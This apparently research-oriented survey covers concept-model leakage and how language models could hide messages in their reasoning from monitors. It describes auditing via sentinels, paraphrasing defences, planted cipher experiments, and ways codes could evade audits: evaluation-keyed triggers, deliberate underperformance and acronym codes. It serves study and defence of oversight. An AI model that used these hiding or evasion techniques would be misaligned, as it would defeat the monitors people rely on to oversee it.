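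A chain of thought can mislead a monitor even if it contains no encoded message. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British simulation in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked GPT-6 Astra's work for violations. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the cases with a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not explain the increase or state the number of cases. The written reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable.

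## How is leakage measured in concept models?

Most measures of leakage compare how well a model's concept values predict the label with how well the true values do. In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, both concepts were absent from every image, yet a network predicted parity from their soft values with 69% accuracy. That accuracy gives a lower bound on how much information leaked.

Odd and even digits were equally common, so parity Y has an entropy H(Y) of one bit. Write Ĉ for the soft values, Ŷ for the network's guess, and h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Then

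I(Y;Ĉ) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y|Ŷ)

H(Y) − H(Y|Ŷ) ≥ 1 − h(0.69) = 1 − 0.893 = 0.107 bits.

The first line holds because the network computes its guess from the soft values alone, so the guess cannot contain more information about parity than they do. The second holds because someone who knows the guess only has to learn whether it is right, which takes at most h(0.69) bits. The true concepts never vary, so they contain no information about parity, and all 0.107 bits are leakage.

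The real amount of leakage could be larger. A network that was certain about 38% of the images and guessed on the rest would also be right 69% of the time, but its soft values would carry 0.38 bits.

### Accuracy above the ceiling

The same comparison works for other models. An engineer trains a classifier on the true concepts and treats its accuracy as the highest a model can reach without leakage. If a model without a side channel scores higher, its concept values must contain information beyond the true concepts. The test needs only concept annotations and one more classifier.

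However, the ceiling depends on the type of classifier. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) used 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-drawn objects, with a label that six concepts determine through a nonlinear rule. A linear classifier given the true concepts reached 85.9% accuracy, while a soft model with a linear label predictor reached 99.8%. The soft model exceeded the linear ceiling by about 14 points, but a flexible classifier could reach 100% from the true concepts, which would leave no excess.

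Errors in a model's predicted concepts can also hide leakage. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, Parisini and colleagues removed two of the five concepts. A classifier given the other three reached 74.9% accuracy, while a soft model reached only 68.2%. The soft model may still leak, because its concept errors can lower accuracy more than leakage raises it.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, adapt the comparison to cases where the full set of concepts predicts the label well. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label and add them one at a time, starting with the weakest. At each step they train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the learned values. Nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the label poorly, so if their learned values predict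 it well, those values probably contain information from elsewhere.

They score each classifier by F1, which combines how many of its positive answers are right with how many of the positive cases it finds. If F_ℓ is the score from the first ℓ of k concepts, then

LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ_ℓ max(F_ℓ(learned) − F_ℓ(true), 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average of F_ℓ(true). Suppose three true concepts give scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as they are added, and the learned ones give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The average gap is 0.17 and Z is 0.33, so LEAK is 0.5. The learned values have closed half the distance to a perfect score.

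On CelebA, where the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, a standard concept bottleneck model had an average leakage score of 0.41. LaBo, which takes its concept values from a pretrained image-and-text network, averaged 0.42. LaBo leaked a little in every concept, whereas most of the standard model's leakage came from a few, notably "big lips" and "bald".

A low score can also mean that the concept values contain little information of any kind. On the bird photographs, LaBo scored 0.01, but its F1 for the species was only 0.27. Debole and colleagues also acknowledge that because the classifiers are linear, they can miss information that only a nonlinear function can decode.

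In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) define leakage as a decision that relevant information does not support, and measure it with a score called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. They also report that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. Any such measure depends on a judgement about which concepts are relevant. It also addresses a different problem from the crow and raven code, in which a relevant concept, black wings, carries the surplus information.

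### Information that the true concepts lack

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage directly as the information about the label y that the soft concepts ĉ add to the hard ones c:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

This quantity cannot exceed I(y;X|c), the information about y in the input that the true concepts leave out. The same information lowers the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues.

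Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate leakage with decision trees. They first train a tree on hard concepts, using yes-or-no questions to sort examples into groups called leaves. They then use a second tree to test whether a soft value can split any leaf further. Both trees have the same minimum leaf size, so a new split should reflect extra information rather than a looser size limit.

Suppose a leaf for birds with black wings holds 50 crows and 50 ravens, and the label is the species, so the label's entropy is one bit. If the question "is the wing value above 0.94?" separates the two species perfectly, the split gains one bit. If it instead produces one group of 40 crows and 10 ravens and another of 10 crows and 40 ravens, each group has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits. Each gain belongs to one leaf and one concept, so the method locates leakage in a particular group of examples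 and a particular concept. It can miss a code spread over several concepts, because a question about any one of them may gain nothing, and it cannot split leaves that are too small.

A more basic limitation is that the definition cannot detect leakage when the true concepts determine the label. In that case H(y|c) is zero, so I(y;ĉ|c) is also zero, whatever the soft values contain. Parisini and colleagues trained a soft model on a version of 3dshapes with this property. With a concept weight λ of 0.01, the model predicted essentially every concept and label correctly, but its label accuracy fell to about 33% when the true concept values replaced its own. The label predictor had evidently learned to use something other than the plain concept values, even though the conditional information for this model is zero.

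### Scores for single concepts and pairs

Parisini and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each learned concept with its own true value. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y)).

It is the extra information that the learned value has about the label, as a share of the label's entropy. For a pair of concepts, the interconcept leakage score is

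ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

Interconcept leakage (ICL) rises when two learned concepts share more information than the true ones do. A model's overall concepts-task leakage (CTL) is an average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is an average over pairs of concepts. Computing either score requires true values for every concept, but doesn't require training another classifier.

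The example of the four bird species shows how these scores differ from conditional information. A second concept, "hooked beak", now separates the two species that share a wing colour. In the last row, the label is the bird's sex, which is unrelated to species.

| Concepts, label and what the learned values contain | I(y;ĉ\|c) | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings only; the value identifies the species | 1 bit | 0.5 | – |
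| Wings and beak; each value identifies the species | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wings only; the value records the beak instead | 1 bit | 0 | – |
| Wings and beak; the two values jointly encode the sex | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, wings and beak already determine the species, so the conditional information is zero. CTL still detects that each value contains two bits about the species, while its true concept contains one.

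In the third row, the value has lost one bit about the wings and gained one about the beak, and the loss and gain cancel in CTL's subtraction. An ordinary accuracy check would reveal the problem, because the model's wing concept would be right only half the time.

The leakage in the fourth row is harder to detect. Each value represents its concept correctly but is slightly above or below its usual level. The two values shift in the same direction for males and in opposite directions for females. Neither value alone is related to sex, and the values are unrelated to each other, so both scores are zero. A label predictor that compares the shifts can still identify the sex of every bird.

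Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned CTL into a training penalty. They estimate the distribution of each concept value with smooth curves, so that gradients can flow through the estimate, and penalise the squared difference between learned and true information. The penalty acts on one concept at a time, so it would not penalise a code like the one for sex. They hoped that lowering CTL would also lower ICL, because the two scores were positively correlated across the concepts of their earlier models. Their ICL divides both terms by the entropies of the learned concepts, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Parisini and colleagues.

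### Do the scores predict interventions?

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores against the harm that leakage does to interventions. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given those concepts. A score of zero means the model's predictor is as accurate on true concepts as one trained on them.

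They trained 60 or 70 models on each of six datasets, varying the concept weight and whether concepts were passed on as probabilities or logits. They also computed an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. For each pair of concepts, this score uses a small network trained to predict one concept's true value from the other's learned value. The table gives each measure's correlation with the intervention score. TabularToy is based on the three-number test of Mahinpei and colleagues.

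| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

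CTL did better than the older score on all six datasets. ICL did better on only three, although Parisini and colleagues write that both scores did better on all six. They also call CTL's correlation significant on every dataset, but its p-value on the second is 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The concept weight could explain part of these correlations, because a low weight tends to increase leakage and make interventions fail. Any measure that falls as the weight rises would therefore correlate with the intervention score to some extent. Comparisons between models with the same accuracy are more persuasive. On 3dshapes, two soft models with weights of 0.1 and 0.01 had perfect concept and label accuracy, but their intervention scores were 0 and 0.67. CTL and ICL clearly separated the two models. The Oracle Impurity Score was too variable to do so, and it was also well above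 zero for hard models, where CTL and ICL stayed close to zero.

Both leakage and unfamiliar input values can cause a poor intervention result, so Parisini and colleagues go too far in treating such a result as proof of leakage. Their warning that a good result does not rule leakage out is better supported. Concept embedding models, whose extra information survives an intervention, can have an intervention score near zero despite severe leakage.

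### What raises the scores

Using CTL and ICL, Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage:

- **A low concept weight.** Both scores fall as λ rises, but they level off above zero. Above a λ of about 10, training often becomes unreliable. On TabularToy, only three of five runs reached 90% label accuracy, and on 3dshapes leakage rose again.
- **Concept values with too much room.** When the true concepts are yes or no, logits leak more than probabilities, and raising λ helps them less.
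- **Missing concepts.** Removing about a third of the concepts raised leakage in eight of nine comparisons.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** A linear predictor with a nonlinear task raised leakage in seven of nine comparisons, since the concept values had to supply combinations that the predictor could not compute. A high λ did not generally make up for this.

A label predictor that is too simple for the task can cause leakage, but designers often choose a linear one because people can read its weights. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training several label predictors on the true concepts. If even the most flexible predictor does badly, the concepts are probably incomplete. If only the linear predictor does badly, it is too simple for the task.

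### How far to trust the estimates

All of these quantities must be estimated from a limited number of examples. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on each example's distance to its nearest neighbours. It works reasonably well for single numbers, but its bias changes with the number of dimensions. The true concept is one number, while an embedding model in their tests represents each concept with 16 numbers, so subtracting one estimate from the other would mix the difference in bias with the leakage.

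For embedding models, they therefore drop the subtraction and report only how much information the vectors contain about the label and about other concepts. Without the true concept as a reference, a high value could partly reflect legitimate information. To reduce this problem for information about other concepts, they chose datasets whose true concepts are almost unrelated. On these datasets, the vectors contained more information about other concepts as the concept weight and the rate of interventions in training increased. In ordinary concept models, by contrast, a higher concept weight had reduced leakage.

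*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates I(y;ĉ|c) with two classifiers. The first predicts the label from the true concepts, and the second predicts it from both the true concepts and the learned concept values. The estimate is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. If those losses are 1.0 and 0.9 bits per example, the estimated leakage is 0.1 bits.

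A classifier's expected loss is never below the true conditional entropy, so each entropy estimate tends to be too high, and the leakage estimate, which is their difference, can err in either direction. It is too high if the first classifier makes poor use of the true concepts, and too low if the second overfits its additional inputs. It can even be negative, although the true amount of information cannot.

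Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they reduced the leakage in 30 steps. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000, input features from 500 to 2,500, and concepts from 50 to 200. The leakage estimates fell as intended in nearly every setting, but they were noisier with little data or high noise. They followed the expected decline more closely with 2,500 features than with 500, and were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200.

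The results also depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest decline and rarely produced negative values. A simple neural network did well at low noise but became more erratic in harder settings. These tests check whether the estimate moves in the right direction, but they don't establish that an estimate of 0.1 bits means 0.1 bits have leaked. The method is therefore safer for comparing similar models than for certifying a single model.

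### A label that skips the concept values

Scores computed from concept values cannot detect when a model predicts the label without using those values. *Measuring What Matters* includes an energy-based concept model that uses the same image encoding to detect the concepts and, until someone intervenes, to predict the label. Its concept values could match the true concepts exactly, making CTL, ICL and I(y;ĉ|c) all zero, while the model still predicted the label from the image.

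In the benchmark, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that assigns the types, so they know which concepts matter. In one test, the list of concepts did not cover every foot shape in the data. When the researchers retrained the energy-based model without the concept-learning part of its loss, its accuracy rose by 8 points, so learning the concepts had made the encoding less useful for predicting the type.

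Another test in the benchmark rounds a model's predicted concept values to 0 or 1. A model that uses only these rounded values should lose no accuracy, and the test needs no concept annotations. On concepts labelled automatically by other models, accuracy fell about as much with the rounded values as with the correct ones. On one such set of concepts, using the correct values lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points for the standard model and 16.3 for the energy-based model, but barely changed it for the embedding model.

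The same fall has different causes in these models. In the standard model, rounding erases extra information from the concept values. In the energy-based model, an intervention also changes how the model predicts the label, so part of the fall comes from the difference between predicting from the image encoding and predicting from the concepts. The embedding model's stability is not evidence that it is free of leakage, because only about 5% of robots met the benchmark's threshold for an intervention, so the test changed the inputs to few of its predictions.

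Detecting such a route takes a test of the predictions themselves, such as Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score.

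## How can hidden content be detected when nobody knows what normal text looks like?

An auditor can compare how much a text helps two equally capable agents, one that may know a hidden code and one that does not. The older approach compares the text with examples that contain no hidden content, so someone must be able to identify such examples.

### Hiding a message from a warden

In the traditional example of steganography, two prison inmates plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. They succeed if the warden can't tell their letters from ordinary ones. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two sources, innocent text (covertext) and text with a hidden message (stegotext). The warden knows how often each covertext occurs and looks for departures from those frequencies.

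The departure is measured by relative entropy. If C is the distribution of covertext and S that of stegotext, then

D(C,S) = Σ C(t) log₂[C(t)/S(t)],

where the sum runs over every possible text t. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) summarises the definition, a code is ε-secure if the relative entropy is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

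Suppose a model normally uses one opening in 90% of its replies and another in 10%. If a code makes it use both equally often, the relative entropy is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits per reply, so the code is not perfectly secure.

A more careful code can hide a fair coin toss in the same two openings. For heads, the model always uses the common opening. For tails, it uses the common opening 80% of the time and the rare one 20% of the time. The common opening still appears in 90% of replies overall, so the relative entropy is zero. A receiver who knows the code can tell from the rare opening that the toss was tails, but no statistical test on the openings can detect the code. This is a coupling, which links messages to texts without changing how often each occurs overall, and a code is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling.

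### Why model reasoning has no innocent reference

Applying this definition to a chain of thought requires a collection of reasoning known to contain no hidden content. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular, because researchers would already need a way to detect hidden content to assemble the collection. Reasoning from another model is a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods.

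Researchers therefore often ask a language model whether a text looks odd. Schulz and colleagues had a monitor score texts from 1 to 10 for suspiciousness. Such scores can help find clumsy codes, but a perfectly secure code looks normal by construction. Odd text is also weak evidence of a code, since it can be a harmless by-product of training. Anwar and colleagues show a strangely worded passage from OpenAI's o3 and say that it could be a code or such a by-product. How illegible DeepSeek R1's reasoning was depended on which provider ran the model, and a code learned in training would not easily explain that difference.

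### Usable information

Anwar and colleagues look instead at what an agent can do with the text. A prisoner who hides an escape plan in a letter wants the other prisoner to act on it, and those actions can reveal the message even when the letter does not.

Mutual information cannot measure this advantage because it does not account for how hard a message is to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. It proposes measuring information relative to a family of decoders, which are all the ways an agent with certain knowledge and computing power could turn a text into a prediction. This measure reduces to mutual information if the family has no limits, but when it does, processing a text can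 increase its usable information, as decrypting a message does.

Anwar and colleagues extend the idea from predictions to any task with a score. Let X be the task as the agent sees it, Y the correct answer and Z the text under suspicion. U_V(Y|X) is the best average score that any decoder in the family V can reach without the text, and U_V(Y|X,Z) is the best with it. The usable information is the improvement:

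I_V(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X).

It can't be negative, because the family must include decoders that ignore the text.

### The steganographic gap

An auditor chooses a task with known answers and gives it to two agents. Each agent does the task once with the text and once without it. One agent, the receiver, may know the code used to hide content in the text. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. When the text is a chain of thought, the receiver is the model that wrote it, since that model reads its own reasoning.

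The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is the fraction of the text's value to the receiver that the sentinel cannot obtain.

Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 80% and the sentinel's from 40% to 50%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. If the sentinel had started at 10% and reached 50%, both agents would have gained 40 points and the gap would be zero, even though their final scores would still be 80% and 50%.

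The classical definition is a special case where the task is to tell whether a text contains a hidden message. Suppose half the replies are innocent and use the two openings at their normal rates, while the other half are coded and use them equally often. A sentinel does best by labelling replies with the common opening innocent and replies with the rare one coded. It is then right 70% of the time, 20 points better than guessing. Anwar and colleagues assume that the receiver always knows which replies are coded, so it gains 50 points. The normalised gap is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If the code is perfectly secure, the sentinel does no better than guessing, so the normalised gap is 1.

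### Tests with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted themselves. They began with a simple cipher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote reasoning for the sentinel with the numbers spelled out as words, and a second copy of the model acted as the sentinel. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a version with some of the words in cipher. Both had to answer immediately.

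The original reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy from 32% to about 91%. With no words in cipher, the sentinel did equally well, so the gap was about zero. With half the words in cipher, the sentinel reached 67%, a gap of 24 points. With every word in cipher, it scored 28%, lower than its score without the text, so its usable information counted as zero and the normalised gap was 1.

Anwar and colleagues also tested models that produced coded reasoning themselves. They trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model to track a coin through a series of flips. One wrote plainly, one used a code word for each side of the coin, and one used two code words for each side. With the plain model as sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.70 for the one-word model and 0.92 for the two-word model. When each model judged its own reasoning, the gap was about zero.

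The gap depended on more than the number of unfamiliar words. When the model with one code word per side acted as sentinel for the model with two, two words were also unfamiliar, but the gap was only 0.29. The sentinel could presumably infer some of the unfamiliar words from the familiar ones.

A harder test gave the text a secret to carry. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on reasoning written in a cipher, then had it write programs that misbehaved on one secret input. The auditing task was to find that input from the reasoning. They excluded any reasoning that stated it plainly. Gains and gaps are in percentage points, with normalised gaps in brackets:

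| Training examples | Receiver's gain | Gap, GPT-4.1 as sentinel | Gap, GPT-5 as sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 | −4.6 (−0.11) | 15.2 (0.32) |
| 3,000 | 81.4 | 7.9 (0.10) | 39.3 (0.48) |
| 4,000 | 88.5 | 7.0 (0.08) | 43.9 (0.50) |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 9.0 (0.10) | 56.3 (0.65) |
| 6,000 | 23.5 | 4.7 (0.20) | 23.5 (1.00) |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Anwar and colleagues' interpretation of the rising normalised gap as a sign that the model was getting better at hiding its reasoning. After 6,000 examples, the receiver found the secret less than a quarter of the time, and the raw gap with GPT-5 fell by more than half. The normalised gap still reached its maximum because it equals 1 whenever the receiver gains anything and the sentinel gains nothing.

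GPT-5 also often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, possibly because of its safety training. A refusal counts as a failure to extract the secret, so part of GPT-5's gap reflects unwillingness to answer. The untrained GPT-4.1 did respond, and it recovered most of what the receiver could.

Helping the sentinel reduced the gap, as it should if the measure works. On the coin task, sentinels with more time to reason about the coded text deciphered the code words more often, and the gap shrank. Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to lower the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It translated the code words into plain language, which raised the sentinel's gain from 3.5 to 48 points and cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06.

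### The choice of task

The same text can have a large gap on one task and almost none on another. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Anwar and colleagues put the words of the reasoning in cipher but left the numbers unchanged. The sentinel could still read off most answers, and the gap was only 2.5 points. They also inserted a remark about being under evaluation into half of the texts and asked whether each text contained one. The receiver was right 87% of the time and the sentinel did no better than chance, a gap of 37 points.

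An auditor who asks about the wrong thing will therefore miss the code. Hidden content that is irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark identifying the company behind a model, also produces no gap. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is rather than how long it is, so even a single bit produces a large gap if it decides the answer.

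The text must also help the receiver. Anwar and colleagues chose problems on which written reasoning makes a large difference. If a model could already solve the problems without writing any steps, there would be almost no gain to compare.

### Leakage that any model can read

A text with a zero gap can still carry more than its plain meaning. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality.

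The trained model and the original Qwen model both predicted the decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy. But the summaries helped the original model about twice as much, so the normalised gap was −1. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the code was public because any capable model can recognise tone, and that the summaries were not steganographic under their definition.

The tone still carried information that the stated facts did not, which is the kind of leakage found in concept models. A loan officer might read such a summary without realising that nationality had shaped it. The sentinel in this experiment shows what another language model can extract, which may be more than a person would notice. Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers as the sentinel when the aim is for people to understand the reasoning.

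The loan test also shows that usable information is hard to estimate. When Anwar and colleagues asked for the applicant's nationality, the summary didn't help either model answer. But nationality determined the decision in this dataset, so a model that can predict the decision has enough information to name the nationality. The prompts failed to elicit that information.

### Finding a suitable sentinel

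The comparison assumes that the two agents differ only in knowledge of the code. Anwar and colleagues give a simple case in which a weak sentinel makes honest text look coded. The correct answer is 0 or 1, and the text contains that number plus random noise. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the number in the text is above one half is right 69% of the time. A sentinel too weak to learn this rule always answers 1 and is right half the time. The gap is 19 points, although nobody has hidden anything. Honest but difficult reasoning can produce a gap in the same way.

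A code can also go undetected when the sentinel is weak. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B model gained 78 points from plain reasoning, compared with the receiver's 59, because it did so badly without help. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still negative, at −2.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the matched sentinel.

An unfamiliar writing style can affect a sentinel's score as much as its ability does. In a related loan test, a sentinel scored 48% on summaries laid out differently from those it had trained on, but 65% when it first rewrote them in its own style.

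Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. But for the most advanced models, the only equally capable sentinel may be a closely related model. If similar training has taught it the same code, the gap would disappear. Anwar and colleagues suggest that shared tendencies are one reason GPT-4.1 could partly read the cipher of its fine-tuned version.

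### What a zero gap can miss

Even perfect estimates would miss some hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any listed task but a positive gap on a task outside the list. Adding tasks can narrow the range of messages that go undetected but cannot eliminate it.

They also prove that a message can be useless during the audit and useful later. Suppose the correct answer is yes or no, and an unrelated switch is on or off at random. The text secretly records "same" if the answer is yes and the switch is on, or if the answer is no and the switch is off, and "different" otherwise. The hidden word reveals nothing about the answer unless the receiver can also see the switch, in which case it reveals the answer completely. In practice, the switch could be anything that differs between testing and real use, including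 whether the model believes it is under evaluation.

The method works only if the auditor can replay the text to both agents and observe their responses safely. It also misses a message that the receiver acts on only after the audit ends.

Finally, the definition uses the best score each agent could reach, but experiments measure only the score each gets with a particular prompt. They therefore raise false alarms when they underestimate the sentinel and miss real codes when they underestimate the receiver. A receiver could hide a code by deliberately doing badly on the auditing task. Anwar and colleagues expect this to be harder than in ordinary tests, because a model that ignored its own reasoning would arouse suspicion. To go unnoticed, it would have to match the performance of the sentinel, whose identity the auditor can keep secret.

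## Does paraphrasing remove hidden content?

Paraphrasing can remove most of the hidden content that depends on a text's exact wording or layout, but it leaves content that depends on what the text says. Researchers test for hidden content by rewording a model's reasoning and checking whether the model then does worse, which would suggest that the original wording carried something useful. They also use paraphrasing as a defence, by having a trusted model rewrite the text before any other model, including the one that wrote it, can use it.

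Paraphrasing is harder to use as a defence than as a test, because a defence has to remove nearly all the hidden content and keep the text good enough to use, while a test only has to disturb a code enough to lower performance.

### A contest between encoder and paraphraser

Language models in 2023 showed no sign of hiding reasoning on their own, so Roger and Greenblatt had no natural codes on which to try the defence. They built codes themselves, using ordinary programs as well as language models, and measured how much of a hidden message survived paraphrasing. If these codes are at least as good as any a language model would devise, the amount that survives is an upper limit on what a model could hide. Each trial had four steps:

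1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A weaker, trusted model paraphrases the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the code but not the message tries to recover the bits from the paraphrase.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing.

The bits are random so that the decoder can't guess them from the question, and the paraphraser is weak so that it can't read the code and copy it into the new text. In most trials, GPT-4 encoded the bits and GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the result. Answer quality matters for both the encoder and the paraphraser, because training would select against a model whose codes made its answers worse, and nobody would use a paraphraser that did the same.

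The questions were 256 varied instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 algebra problems from AQuA. Two of the six codes shifted the probabilities of words, as watermarks for AI text do. A third opened the answer with one of 16 sentences, which can carry 4 bits. In a fourth, the model began by stating its age, a number from 0 to 63, which can carry 6 bits. The acronym code turned 30 bits into six characters and worked them into the answer as a name, such as a town called NNOLMH. For the last code, the model devised its own way to hide 30 bits in each answer.

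Roger and Greenblatt tried two instructions for the paraphraser. The first was to keep all the information in the answer. The second, which also included the question, was to keep only the relevant information. This should remove a chatbot's age from most answers.

### From recovered messages to bits

A decoder that recovers some messages and loses others has received only part of the information. Channel capacity measures that part as the largest number of bits a message can reliably carry from sender to receiver. If each message has n bits and the decoder recovers a fraction f of the messages perfectly, Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

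C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

If each message has 4 bits and the decoder gets half of the messages exactly right, C is about 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits.

The last two terms are the information someone would still need to correct the decoder's output. The decoder is wrong half the time, so learning whether its output is right takes one bit. When it is wrong, picking the true message from the other 15 takes log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits, which averages to 1.95 bits over all messages. The total is 2.95 bits, leaving 1.05 of the original 4. For long messages, C is close to fn. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message from one answer out of 20, C is about 1.2 bits per answer.

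The formula can underestimate the capacity because it treats every wrong message as completely scrambled. If each wrong message in the example had just one wrong bit, there would be 4 alternatives instead of 15, and the capacity would be 2 bits. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and concluded that the choice of estimate made little difference, although one of the two gave far lower values for some codes.

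### What got past the paraphraser

Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answer's quality. Afterwards, nearly all carried fewer than 2 bits. The shortest answers averaged about 750 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is at most about 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which Roger and Greenblatt round to 3.

This is a small share of what the text could hold. The word choices in Llama 2's answers to the AlpacaEval questions had an average entropy of 783 bits, which is the most a code could carry without changing how often the model uses each wording.

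Only the acronym code and the code the model devised itself got more than 1 bit through, and they also lowered quality the most. The acronym code survived because it is hard for a paraphraser to detect that a town name such as NNOLMH is a message. For such cases, Roger and Greenblatt estimate a capacity of about nq(1 − q) if the decoder and the paraphraser each independently detect an n-bit message in a fraction q of answers. If both detect 90% of 30-bit messages, the capacity is still about 2.7 bits.

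A judge that penalised suspicious-looking answers detected the plain version of the acronym code. A second version used the same judge to check each answer and replaced suspicious ones with ordinary answers that contained no message. This version still sent an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality.

On the open-ended questions, paraphrasing GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers lowered their score, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred them to a reference answer, by 8%. On the algebra problems, the loss was very small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Paraphrased GPT-4 reasoning scored better than reasoning GPT-3.5 wrote itself, even when GPT-3.5 was given GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphraser had not simply solved the problems again. However, the algebra scores did not take into account whether the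 final answer was correct.

A paraphraser can also change the substance of a text. In one example, the first model multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser corrected the product to 1/208, so the paraphrase contained reasoning that the first model hadn't done.

At 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo would have added only about 5% to the cost, but users would have waited about 50% longer.

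### Why paraphrase at several points

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a reasoning text of 30 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, could still carry 90 bits, enough to record a 27-digit number. If the paraphraser works only on the finished text, it protects later readers but does not affect the model's own calculation, because the model was reading its original wording while writing.

Roger and Greenblatt therefore propose paraphrasing at several points. The model writes a passage, the paraphraser rewrites it, and the model continues from the rewritten version. The model then has to get each intermediate result of a hidden calculation past the paraphraser before using it. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 12-digit number needs about 13 kilobytes of text, and a calculation that depends on several such numbers needs several times as much.

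Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this makes encoded reasoning mostly useless. That is plausible for calculations with large intermediate results, but some results are small. The position of a ball under one of five cups takes only 2.3 bits, which is less than the limit for a single kilobyte. But the limit is an average, and a message can approach it reliably only if it is repeated over a long stretch of text. A position encoded once would often be decoded incorrectly, and the errors would build up over a long game.

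The 90-bit figure is also an extrapolation, since the experiments measured single answers of about a kilobyte. It could be too high for real models, because the human-designed codes used shared keys and long computations that a model might not manage while writing. It could also be too low, because a very capable model might exploit regularities in language that no human designer would think of. This is more likely if the writing model is much more capable than the paraphraser.

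### Rewording as a test

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of the test a few months before the defence experiments. They had a language model paraphrase the first one or more sentences of a chain of thought, then had the original model continue from there and answer. They didn't paraphrase the whole chain because its last sentences usually state the answer, which would survive any paraphrase. They also didn't show the paraphraser the question, so that it would be less likely to improve the argument.

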